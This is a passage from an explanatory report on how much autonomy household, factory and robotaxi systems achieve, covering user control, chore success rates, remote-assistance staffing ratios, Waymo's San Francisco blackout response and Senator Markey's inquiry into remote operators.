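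The user-programmed robot scored higher than the manufacturer-programmed one, which supports Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can both be high. But its score of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale and well below 3.4, so programming preserves only part of the feeling of control. The comparison also favours the user-programmed robot, because its description said the user could take over with a controller, while the description of the fully autonomous robot said it could start some chores without a command. People may have been reacting to those differences as much as to who wrote the program.

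Programming gives users much more control before a task than during it. A user who has shown the robot how to water the plants has decided how much water each one gets, but not what the robot should do if it finds a broken pot. Programming also takes time. The expert needed about two hours to prepare IHMC's humanoid for a new door, whereas Yang and colleagues' participants only had to imagine teaching their robot. These drawbacks probably matter least for chores that rarely change and that people repeat often enough to make the teaching worthwhile.

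How much control people wanted also depended on what could go wrong. For watering plants and fetching the post, they preferred the robots that acted on their own. They mostly wanted to steer the robot when it was feeding the dog or playing a board game with their ill mother, and this preference was stronger when it was fetching medicine or making a snack for a child with allergies. If buyers feel the same way, a single household robot may have to act autonomously for some chores and as an extension of its owner for others.

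### From the laboratory to daily use

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't need an assistive arm. Javdani and colleagues ran their feeding experiment with able-bodied volunteers, and Yang and colleagues leave studies of disabled users to future research. Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to disabled people, who may experience agency differently.

Someone who can't use a joystick needs more help, but may control an arm through muscle or brain signals, which Farhadi and colleagues describe as noisy and variable, even for the same person. These signals give the robot less information about what help the user wants. If each signal is only 1.5 times likelier when the user wants the left cup, instead of four times, the robot needs seven signals to reach the 0.94 probability it reached before with two nudges.

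The few studies with disabled people suggest that control matters to them too. In a study by D.-J. Kim and others, described by Collier and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but the people who steered the arm manually were more satisfied on average at the end. Javdani and colleagues add that both modes took about the same time, so autonomy had less of an advantage than in their own feeding experiment. In a study of robot-assisted feeding for people with mobility impairments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

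These results count against assuming that disabled people will want as much automation as possible. But participants in such studies can already operate the robot somehow. For someone who can't steer an arm at all, the alternative to an autonomous arm may be a carer holding the fork, and we can't learn from comparing joystick settings which of those would make the person feel more in control of a meal.

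Users' opinions may also change with time. The volunteers took only five bites with each arrangement, whereas someone who uses an arm every day will learn to predict what it does. One of Javdani and colleagues' volunteers disliked the more active robot at first but began to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. However, their arm sometimes pulled the fork back to the wrong spot because its camera had misjudged where the food was. That is a minor nuisance in an experiment, but at three meals a day it could be enough to make someone stop using the arm.

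## How much physical work robots now finish without human help

The most useful measure of household and factory robots is how often they finish a whole job without anyone stepping in. A household robot's owner may be out at work, and a factory saves little labour if it keeps a person beside every machine. Someone eating with an assistive arm, by contrast, is there to correct a misplaced fork. By late 2026, the best household and factory robots could repeat one narrow job for hours almost unaided, but even a leading company's robot finished only a little over half the chores it tried in homes it had never entered.

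### From a person's movements to a robot's

Many of the newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Training usually starts with teleoperation, in which an operator steers the robot through a chore, such as putting a cup in the sink, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions, the instruction and the operator's commands. Engineers then train the network to predict the commands from the rest of the recording. If the operator moved the gripper three centimetres to the left and the network predicts two, the training software adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of recorded moments. Engineers often use a network that has already learned to connect pictures with words, so it can recognise a cup before it is trained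 on any robot recordings.

When the robot works alone, the network's predictions replace the operator's commands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model with three layers that run at different speeds. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction and puts the steps in order. The middle layer sets target positions for all the joints 200 times a second, and the bottom layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. No person could approve 200 movements a second, so people can direct such a robot only by instructing it or stopping it. Figure's earlier announcement, *Helix*, says people could give a robot a new skill by talking to it, where each skill once took hundreds of demonstrations.

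Skilled operators seldom miss the handle of a cup, so a robot trained to copy them has few examples of what to do after missing it. If its gripper drifts two centimetres past the handle, the camera shows a scene unlike those in the training data. The network's next prediction is then likely to be worse, and the gripper drifts further.

The human corrections that robot makers collect for training supply the missing examples, because each one starts from a mistake the robot made. But they help only with mistakes that someone notices and corrects by guiding the robot, because an owner who refolds a crumpled shirt by hand leaves no recording.

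### A general model with a list of skills

Researchers at Stanford and Caltech tried doing without the learned middle layer in *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They connected OpenAI's Astra, a general model that handles both images and text, to a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. They gave the model ready-made skills for walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking an object out of one. Astra chooses a skill and a target rather than controlling the joints, receives a report on whether the skill worked, and chooses again.

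The robot first explores the kitchen, taking pictures and scanning with a laser. Astra uses these to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator, which helps it keep track of things the robot can't see. In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to get it and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine is out of view, so the robot uses stored images to find the right drawer. It then opens the drawer, hands over the medicine and bins the carton. In the other, it gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice.

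HomeBody needs no new training for a new kitchen, and its designers can swap in a better general model. But it can only combine the skills in its library, so without a folding skill it can't fold a towel, however much information Astra has about towels. A vision-language-action model can in principle learn any movement in its training data, including pulling a duvet flat, but its owner is less likely to know what it will do next. A log of named skills is easier to follow than a stream of joint positions, so HomeBody may better meet the need for predictability that the IHMC researchers identified.

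Whether milk has "gone bad" is partly a matter of judgement, and an owner who disagrees with the robot may not find out until it has thrown the milk away. Two demonstrations in one kitchen are too few to show how often the robot would misjudge the milk or drop the carton. The robot is also slow, and the video of it taking an object from a drawer plays at up to 14 times real speed.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

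Figure's test of its newer model, Helix 2.5, gives more evidence about reliability. According to results published in September 2026, the company's humanoid robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Engineers had trained it for these three chores elsewhere. They collected no data in the test homes and didn't adjust the model between homes.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules for Figure's tests of a humanoid robot. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with one minute per toy. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet to the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth. Figure gave no partial credit, and an attempt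 failed if a person stepped in for safety.

The robot finished 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. It succeeded with 67% of the beds, 62% of the towels and 40% of the living rooms, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工*. An otherwise identical model trained on the same chores without Figure's pretraining finished 9%.

That pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things, which participants record with a phone app or wearable cameras, as Леви explains in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. The two models differed only in their pretraining, so the comparison is good evidence that watching people helped the robot. But the sixfold gain is partly due to a weak baseline. The 9% model started from random numbers, whereas the company's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network that already understood images and language. Figure also reports a more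 modest but perhaps more useful result. Helix 2.5, tested in unfamiliar homes and trained on half as much chore-specific data, matched the success rate of a Helix 02 model tested in the place where it had trained.

Figure chose the chores, ran the test and counted the successes. It says the scoring was blind, but Gulf News notes that the results have not been independently peer reviewed. With 420 attempts, chance could move the overall success rate by about five percentage points either way. The uncertainty is larger than that because attempts in the same home share a layout and often the same awkward bed. All the homes were in one region. The robot had also already learned the three chores, so the test didn't measure how it would handle a new one.

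The rate also combines very different failures. A robot that leaves one of 15 toys under the sofa has saved its owner most of the work, and the owner could leave it alone all afternoon, but it counts as a failure just like a robot that knocks over a lamp. The 56% figure may therefore understate how useful the robot would be and overstate how safely it could work in an empty house.

### Thirty steps at 98% each

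The living-room chores were probably harder partly because they had more steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the robot finishes an n-step chore with probability pⁿ. Even a robot that succeeds at 98% of steps would finish only about 55% of 30-step chores (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55).

| Success per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
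| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

We can use the same formula to work out the success rate per toy from the rate for the whole room. If we treat each of 14 toys as one step, a 40% success rate for the room means the robot succeeded with about 94% of toys. To clear 95% of rooms, it would have to succeed with 99.6% of toys, which means cutting its failure rate per toy to about a seventeenth of the present rate.

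Real steps aren't independent. A dim room or a slippery duvet can spoil several steps in a row. Failures are then concentrated in a few chores, and the robot finishes more of the others than the formula predicts. Robots can also recover. Suppose the robot that succeeds at 98% of steps notices half of its failures and retries each one once, with the same chance of success. It then finishes 74% of 30-step chores instead of 55%. If it notices nine failures in ten, it finishes 93%. Noticing mistakes can therefore improve a robot as much as making fewer of them. Infobae reports some progress on recovery, with Figure's robot stepping back, changing its stance or walking round the bed to fix a bad fold.

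Human help can fill the same gap. If a robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time, a 30-step chore produces 0.6 failures on average. If the robot detected every failure and asked for help, a person would answer about three requests for every five chores, and the owner would see the robot finish nearly all of them. A company that reports only finished chores could truthfully claim a success rate near 100%, even though the robot can finish only about 55% of them alone.

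### Narrow jobs and long runs

Robots do much better when a job is short and a failure doesn't affect the next attempt. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed 14 tasks in February for the research group Epoch AI, relying heavily on companies' own reports. They judged that only two, picking varied items in warehouses and underwater inspection, had reached full commercial use. They rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as proven only in the laboratory, and cooking as at the earliest stage of research.

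The longest run without help in the review comes from DYNA Robotics, whose robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. About five napkins came out badly, but each was a separate job, so a bad fold affected only that napkin and the robot carried on. DYNA's robot later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them were good enough to accept. That acceptance rate doesn't account for any help the robot had from laundry staff.

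Robots succeed less often as the objects they handle become more varied. Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in offices and on campuses in eight-hour shifts for over six months, and said that many unusual cases needed teleoperation. By contrast, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stows stock, calls for a person in the rare cases when it can't handle an item. Vulcan works in an area that people don't enter, and a warehouse can arrange its shelves to suit the robot, which few families would do with their kitchens.

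Figure's best-known factory work was similarly narrow. Over ten months in 2025, an earlier humanoid, Figure 02, picked up sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina and positioned them for welding. BMW added safety barriers and improved the factory's 5G coverage for the pilot. Market Business News reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours and helped to produce over 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds and three parts per car. The hours are equivalent to one robot working about six hours each working day. These totals are good evidence that the robot could keep going for months, but they don't include how often a worker had to free a jammed part or restart the robot.

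Some factories report higher reliability. Embodied AI says its two-armed factory robot reached 98% on a cable-handling task for an electronics manufacturer that had asked for 90%. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) describes a Chinese robot, PIABOT's G2, that completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial. A run of that length doesn't rule out a true error rate of about one in 760 tasks, or one error every two or three hours at the trial's speed. It is unclear whether that rate would matter on a line that makes seat-belt parts.

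Data on human interventions is harder to find than reports of robots' successes. Nexithon Technologies observes that nobody publishes a working humanoid's uptime, its output per hour, or the share of tasks in which it needs a person. DYNA's napkin run and Figure's home test are unusual because the companies said how they treated human help. A factory could easily measure how often a robot needs help by counting each time someone touched the robot, its controls or an object it had dropped, and dividing by the hours of useful work.

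### Orders, deliveries and remote experts

Most robots at work today follow fixed programs, so they involve no such uncertainty. Market Business News reports that factories were operating five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, and installed over 600,000 that year. Humanoids are far rarer. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is one for every 250 industrial robots in operation. Zhou thought only a few thousand of the humanoids were doing work, and that people had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

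Agility Robotics has one of the longest commercial records with humanoid robots. The company announced in October that its robot, Digit, had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia under a contract that began in June 2024 (Agility Robotics, 2026). The logistics company GXO runs the warehouse and plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027.

Agility's minimum total of 100,000 totes averages only about 120 a day, an hour's work at one tote every 30 seconds, although the actual total may be higher and the robots may have started slowly. Nexithon Technologies found three robots listed for the GXO site in Agility's slides. Agility reports about 98% accuracy there "while on-task", which excludes time when a robot was waiting or broken.

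Agility's business still appears very small. It had revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales in the first half of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' reading of the company's stock-market filing. Agility has an order for 1,000 robots worth more than $300 million, but the order comes entirely from one related company and depends on Agility meeting agreed milestones. The number of robots in use is also uncertain. Schaeffler, a German parts maker that has invested in Agility, says three Digit robots work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said his company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

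1X has orders for its NEO robot and a factory to build it, but the accounts reviewed here do not show that a paying customer has received one. The company said it sold its entire first year's production, over 10,000 robots, in five days. In April 2026, the robots leaving the factory were going to 1X's own laboratory and to internal home tests. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In November, SMARTmania wrote about the first owners in the future tense.

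1X's NEO robot is supposed to do familiar chores without help. For an unfamiliar chore, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, whom the company calls an expert, and approves the remote connection by voice or phone when the session starts. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset to see the room through two cameras in NEO's head and steers the robot through the job. Lights beside the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected, and 1X says it blurs people in the expert's view. Owners can also use a headset to steer the robot themselves, even from another country.

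Booking an expert to operate NEO remotely is closer to hiring a remote cleaner than to the remote assistance that robotaxis receive, because the expert directs the robot's movements. Help by appointment also comes too late for sudden problems, such as a glass rolling towards the edge of a table. NEO therefore acts as an autonomous agent on familiar chores and extends the expert's skill on unfamiliar ones. It extends the owner's skill only when the owner takes the controls.

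We don't have a reliable figure for how many chores 1X's robot NEO finishes unaided. SMARTmania mentions a company video in which NEO appears to water a plant by itself, but Rivière and Denain thought 1X's plant-watering demonstration did not look autonomous. In an early press trial, a person controlled the robot, and it still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The operator presumably knew how to close a dishwasher, so the robot's body or controls must have been part of the problem, which better training data alone wouldn't fix. 1X has since given NEO new hands that can sense touch and control their force. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) still considered reliable autonomy the missing part.

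Tesla has even less evidence of Optimus working outside its own buildings, because it has delayed deliveries to other companies until around the end of 2027. According to SMARTmania, people remotely controlled part of what the robots did while serving drinks at an event in October 2024, and Musk didn't mention this on stage. In a later demonstration, Optimus dropped a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin in a training warehouse, after somebody had already taken the bag out and closed it. Such demonstrations can't show how often the robot would finish the job in a customer's building.

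### Whether more data will close the gap

Roboticists disagree about whether training on more recordings will make these robots reliable. Ken Goldberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, says robots have nothing comparable to the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person 100,000 years to read. He calls this the "100,000-year data gap". He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they can then collect data as they work. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba, argues that people handle objects largely by touch, and that videos of human hands leave out most of the information about touch.

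Levine and many other researchers in robot learning expect training on many tasks to work better than separate programs for each. Rivière and Denain cite some good evidence for this, a Toyota Research Institute comparison covering 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all the tasks, a model with broad pretraining did as well as or better than models trained for a single task. Levine agrees with Goldberg that working robots should collect their own data. They differ mainly on how much of a robot's ability should come from engineers' code before it starts collecting data.

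Levi reports that Figure's Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 2,100 years of video per year. At that rate, Figure would need 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video. This comparison is rough, because a minute of someone folding towels doesn't contain the same information as a minute of reading. Still, it suggests that video from thousands of people can narrow the data gap much faster than teleoperated robots can, if robots can learn from it.

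The 30-home test suggests that they can, at least for some chores. In a separate experiment, Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, with the last using eight times as much as the first. The models' errors in predicting movements fell steadily with each doubling, and Figure could forecast the last model's error almost exactly from the results of the others. But the experiment covered only three doublings and measured predicted movements, not finished chores, so Figure can't tell from it how much video it would need to get from 56% to 95%.

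Researchers also haven't settled which recordings help most. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on human behaviour and then adapted it to the chores. Physical Intelligence found that its models treated human and robot recordings as quite different until it trained them on more robot data from a wider range of tasks. On that evidence, human video can supplement robot experience but not replace it. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered homes from human video alone, but walking requires less precision than grasping, since a robot can cross a room with a ten-centimetre error that would make it miss a glass.

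In another approach, people record demonstrations with a tool that resembles the robot's hand. This makes demonstrations cheaper because nobody needs to bring a robot into the home. *RDT2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used a portable hand-held device to collect over 10,000 hours of household tasks. That is just over a year of continuous recording, far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years. The model is designed to control different robots without new training for each situation.

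Brooks's objection about touch has held up better than a blanket claim that robots can't learn from video. A clumsy grip is good enough for handling towels, duvets and toys, but not for turning a key in a lock. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across a set of difficult manual tasks that included turning a key. The person who devised the tasks called the key especially hard for a robot that can't sense force.

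Some researchers who favour learning now record touch as well. In an NVIDIA project described by ROBOTERA (2026), the maker of the robot's hands, people wore a device that recorded their finger movements and fingertip force. A two-armed robot trained on these recordings prepared banana yogurt in 60% of attempts, scooped granola in 80%, and struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water in 75%. Nobody had to teleoperate the robot to teach it these tasks, which supports Levine's confidence in learning, but the training data included touch, which Brooks says video lacks.

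The results so far suggest that learning helps robots attempt many different chores, and that careful engineering of the workplace helps them succeed nearly every time. Household robots need both range and reliability, and we can't tell from a single test how quickly they are improving. If Figure's failures in unfamiliar homes halved every year, its robot would finish about 95% of the same chores by September 2029, but if they fell by a fifth each year, it would still fail at more than one in five.

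## How many robots one person can look after

A household robot that finished 95% of its chores would still need a person's help with the rest. The cost of that help depends on fan-out, the number of robots one person can look after at once. Robotaxis provide the best evidence, because thousands of them already carry paying passengers with no driver on board.

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich, Jacob Crandall and colleagues, who studied how people manage several robots, expressed fan-out as a formula:

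fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Suppose the cup-fetching robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the person can help nine other robots for a minute each, so they can look after ten robots in total, a fan-out of ten. A teleoperated robot stops being useful as soon as its operator looks away, so its neglect time is zero and its fan-out is one.

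| Robot works alone for | Then needs help for | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Any length of time | 1 |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 |
| 9 minutes | 10 seconds | 55 |
| 59 minutes | 1 minute | 60 |

A high fan-out can mean that robots seldom need help or that people help them quickly. A robot that needs ten seconds of help every nine minutes has nearly the same fan-out as one that needs a minute every hour, although the first needs help more than six times as often.

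The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes the person never rests, switches between robots instantly and never has two robots in trouble at the same moment. The engineer Mary Cummings and colleagues later added the time robots spend waiting for a busy operator, which lowers the result.

### When many robots need help at once

Companies can shorten waits by having a pool of helpers answer requests from the whole fleet. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 needs one minute of help an hour, a rate invented for this example. That adds up to 3,000 minutes of help an hour, which keeps 50 people busy on average. With 70 on duty, about 20 are usually free. If requests arrive at random, a standard formula for staffing call centres predicts that only about one in 200 will have to wait.

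If 300 cars need help at the same moment, they need 300 minutes of it in total. The rest of the fleet still occupies about 50 of the 70 helpers, so the remaining 20 take 15 minutes to clear the backlog. If no other car needed help, all 70 could clear it in a little over four minutes.

If the same event doubles the rate at which every car asks for help, 100 minutes of work arrive each minute, and 70 people can do only 70 of them. The backlog grows by 30 requests a minute until the event ends, and each new request waits longer than the one before. A company that staffs its support centre for an average hour can cope easily on most days and still fail badly in an emergency.

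### How a Waymo car gets advice

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Waymo's remote assistance agents don't monitor the cars and respond only when a car sends a request, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026).

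Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a van and its software can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. The car sends a request, and a computer passes it to an available human agent qualified to answer that type of question. The agent looks at the scene and either answers the question or suggests a path round the van. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

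In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo described a case in which an agent suggested a route but the car waited until the road was clear, because it had detected a cyclist about to cross. Waymo also said that its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Some requests are unrelated to driving, such as those to check whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

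Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. A specially trained team can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, to move it from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, the team had used the tool only in training.

A Waymo car usually keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice. If it has to stop until someone confirms that it can go, it drops to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and temporarily stops being an autonomous agent. A car can switch between these arrangements several times in one trip.

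### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars means

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. At the $25 hourly wage used earlier, that would come to 58 cents per car per hour. This supports the makers' claim that a robot company can afford to keep people on call once nobody has to steer the robots.

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* treats the ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The ratio does rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving them. If all 3,000 cars were on the road, the agents could give each one an average of at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. By contrast, Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, enough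 for 20 minutes of attention per car each hour, though they have since relaxed the rule.

But the ratio doesn't show how often people help. An agent could give eight ten-second answers in 84 seconds. A company whose cars each needed eight answers an hour could employ the same 70 people as a company whose cars each needed one a day, if the second company kept more staff in reserve. The ratio also doesn't show how many of the cars are on the road at any moment.

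The fleet has grown since then. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, apparently its whole fleet. If it still had 70 agents on duty, each would look after about 64 cars, but it may well have hired more.

Data from California give a better idea of how often the cars get help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 in which Waymo's remote staff helped a car. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. Waymo's cars averaged about 190 miles a day in February, so at that rate each would need this help roughly once a day.

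The true rate of requests is probably higher. California's regulator counts a stop only if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Hubbard's figure probably follows that rule, so it would omit questions that agents answer in a few seconds. Even if each counted stop took an agent five minutes, these stops would occupy only about six agents on average. The other agents must be handling shorter requests, helping cars in other states, or waiting for the next request.

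For a forecast to 2030, the trend matters more than the current level. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile over time. But Hubbard found 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, while total mileage rose by 18%. If this rate stays flat, the work of handling these stops will grow as fast as mileage, as people who expect shared control to last predict. However, two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo's short requests could be falling even if its long stops are not.

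Motional, another robotaxi company, gave Markey some evidence for the makers' view. In 2022, about 90% of its remote assistance involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 only about 6% did, because its cars had become better at changing lanes and going around them. But these figures are shares of all remote assistance, so they don't show whether the total fell.

None of these figures include the people who help in person. Waymo's cars can't drive off if a passenger leaves a door open, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* reports that tow-truck drivers can earn more than $20 for closing one. They also retrieve cars that run out of charge, and one tow operator complained of spending up to an hour looking for the car. Even a task as trivial as closing a door requires someone to be at the car, so a complete measure of fan-out would include these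 workers' time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. But a car sometimes sends a request for a human agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

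Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars began sending far more requests than usual at about 5 pm and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 pm and tried to park the cars or bring them back to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all of these were at dark traffic lights. After more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it.

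The requests came together because they had the same cause. Spread evenly over those 11 hours, 1,593 stops would have come to fewer than three a minute, which 70 agents could have handled comfortably. But if all 829 cars had at once sent a request that took a minute to answer, 70 agents would have needed 12 minutes to get through them, even with no requests from other cities. Waymo hasn't said how many agents it had on duty that evening, but its account matches the queue example, where the backlog keeps growing until someone takes cars off the road.

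The delays also disrupted emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

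The two accounts differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, whereas the city had records of at least four. The city warns that its staff were too busy to write everything down, and that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, declined at a January hearing to say how many cars had stalled. The company published the figures three weeks later.

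When Waymo's agents couldn't keep up, firefighters and dispatchers had to help the cars instead. Because some of the work fell on people it doesn't employ, Waymo has less reason to keep as many spare staff as the city would like. Since July 2026, California has required companies to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency services, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Waymo already had one in December 2025, but its staff didn't answer quickly enough.

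Waymo has mostly responded by reducing the need for help. Its software now raises an alarm when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there need to request help less often. Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can offer fewer cars, call in more people or transfer work to another centre.

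The power cut supports the IHMC researchers' argument that more capable robots depend on people in new ways. A human driver who reached a dark junction that night didn't have to phone anyone for help. But Waymo's remedy supports the robot makers' side, because it removed much of a common reason for the cars to ask for help. The city also wants companies to plan for earthquakes, which might knock out mobile networks as well as the lights. Marking a district on a map won't help a car that has lost its connection, so the car would need to get out of the way by itself.

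### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to say how often people intervene. Only Waymo had agents overseas, and the delay between car and agent varied widely.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Delay in one direction, in milliseconds |
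|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation. The office is right that the public can't judge claims of autonomy without knowing how often people help. May Mobility replied that the rates change constantly and aren't comparable between companies. That is a reason to agree on a common definition rather than withhold the rates, and California's two-minute rule shows that a regulator can write one.

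The office's argument about delays is less convincing. Waymo's agents take seconds to look at a scene and reply, so another tenth of a second in transmission hardly matters. The car also handles emergency braking without them and checks their advice when it arrives. In Aurora's system, a truck that gets no reply pulls off the road or makes another safe manoeuvre. An unanswered request then makes the delivery late, as long as there is somewhere safe to stop.

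Delay matters far more when a person is driving the car remotely. Research the office cites suggests a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla, which has the most reason to publish its delay, didn't give a figure.

Tesla says its staff take direct control only as a last resort, and the car must be moving at 2 miles per hour or less when they do. They can also move it a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its computer. The car extends the skill of a person in Austin or Palo Alto during a takeover but otherwise drives itself. Takeovers are meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a police officer to reach it. This might have helped San Francisco's ambulance crew, although one remote driver can move only one car at a time and would have faced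 the same queue.

The best evidence on whether the cars reject bad advice is a US National Transportation Safety Board finding, reported by Markey's office, that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. Waymo says its software refuses unsafe suggestions, and it did delay one in the cyclist example, but there the car had its own evidence that the path wasn't clear. If a car asks about a school bus because it can't interpret the signals, it has little basis for rejecting the answer, so the safeguard is weakest when the car most needs a person's help.

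The school bus case counts against the makers' claim that their cars can do all the driving safely without remote help. It also counts against the view that human involvement is a safeguard, since the person made the error in this case. How well anyone can judge a scene after a few seconds is a question for research on supervisors' attention.

### A good crash record and a freeway ban

The makers' strongest evidence is Waymo's low rate of crashes that injure people. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's claim that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. Waymo compared its crash rate per mile with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

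Such comparisons depend on counting both sides' crashes in the same way. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor crashes, but people often don't report theirs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, tried to correct for this. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how the institute took several companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as cases where the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred. The institute also concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often, and its finding is reassuring because it doesn't sell the cars.

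Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The warning is fair, but today's cars could as easily be better than the average as worse. Hubbard reports that collisions in California fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though the cars drove further. The third-quarter rate was six per million miles, counting any contact, however slight.

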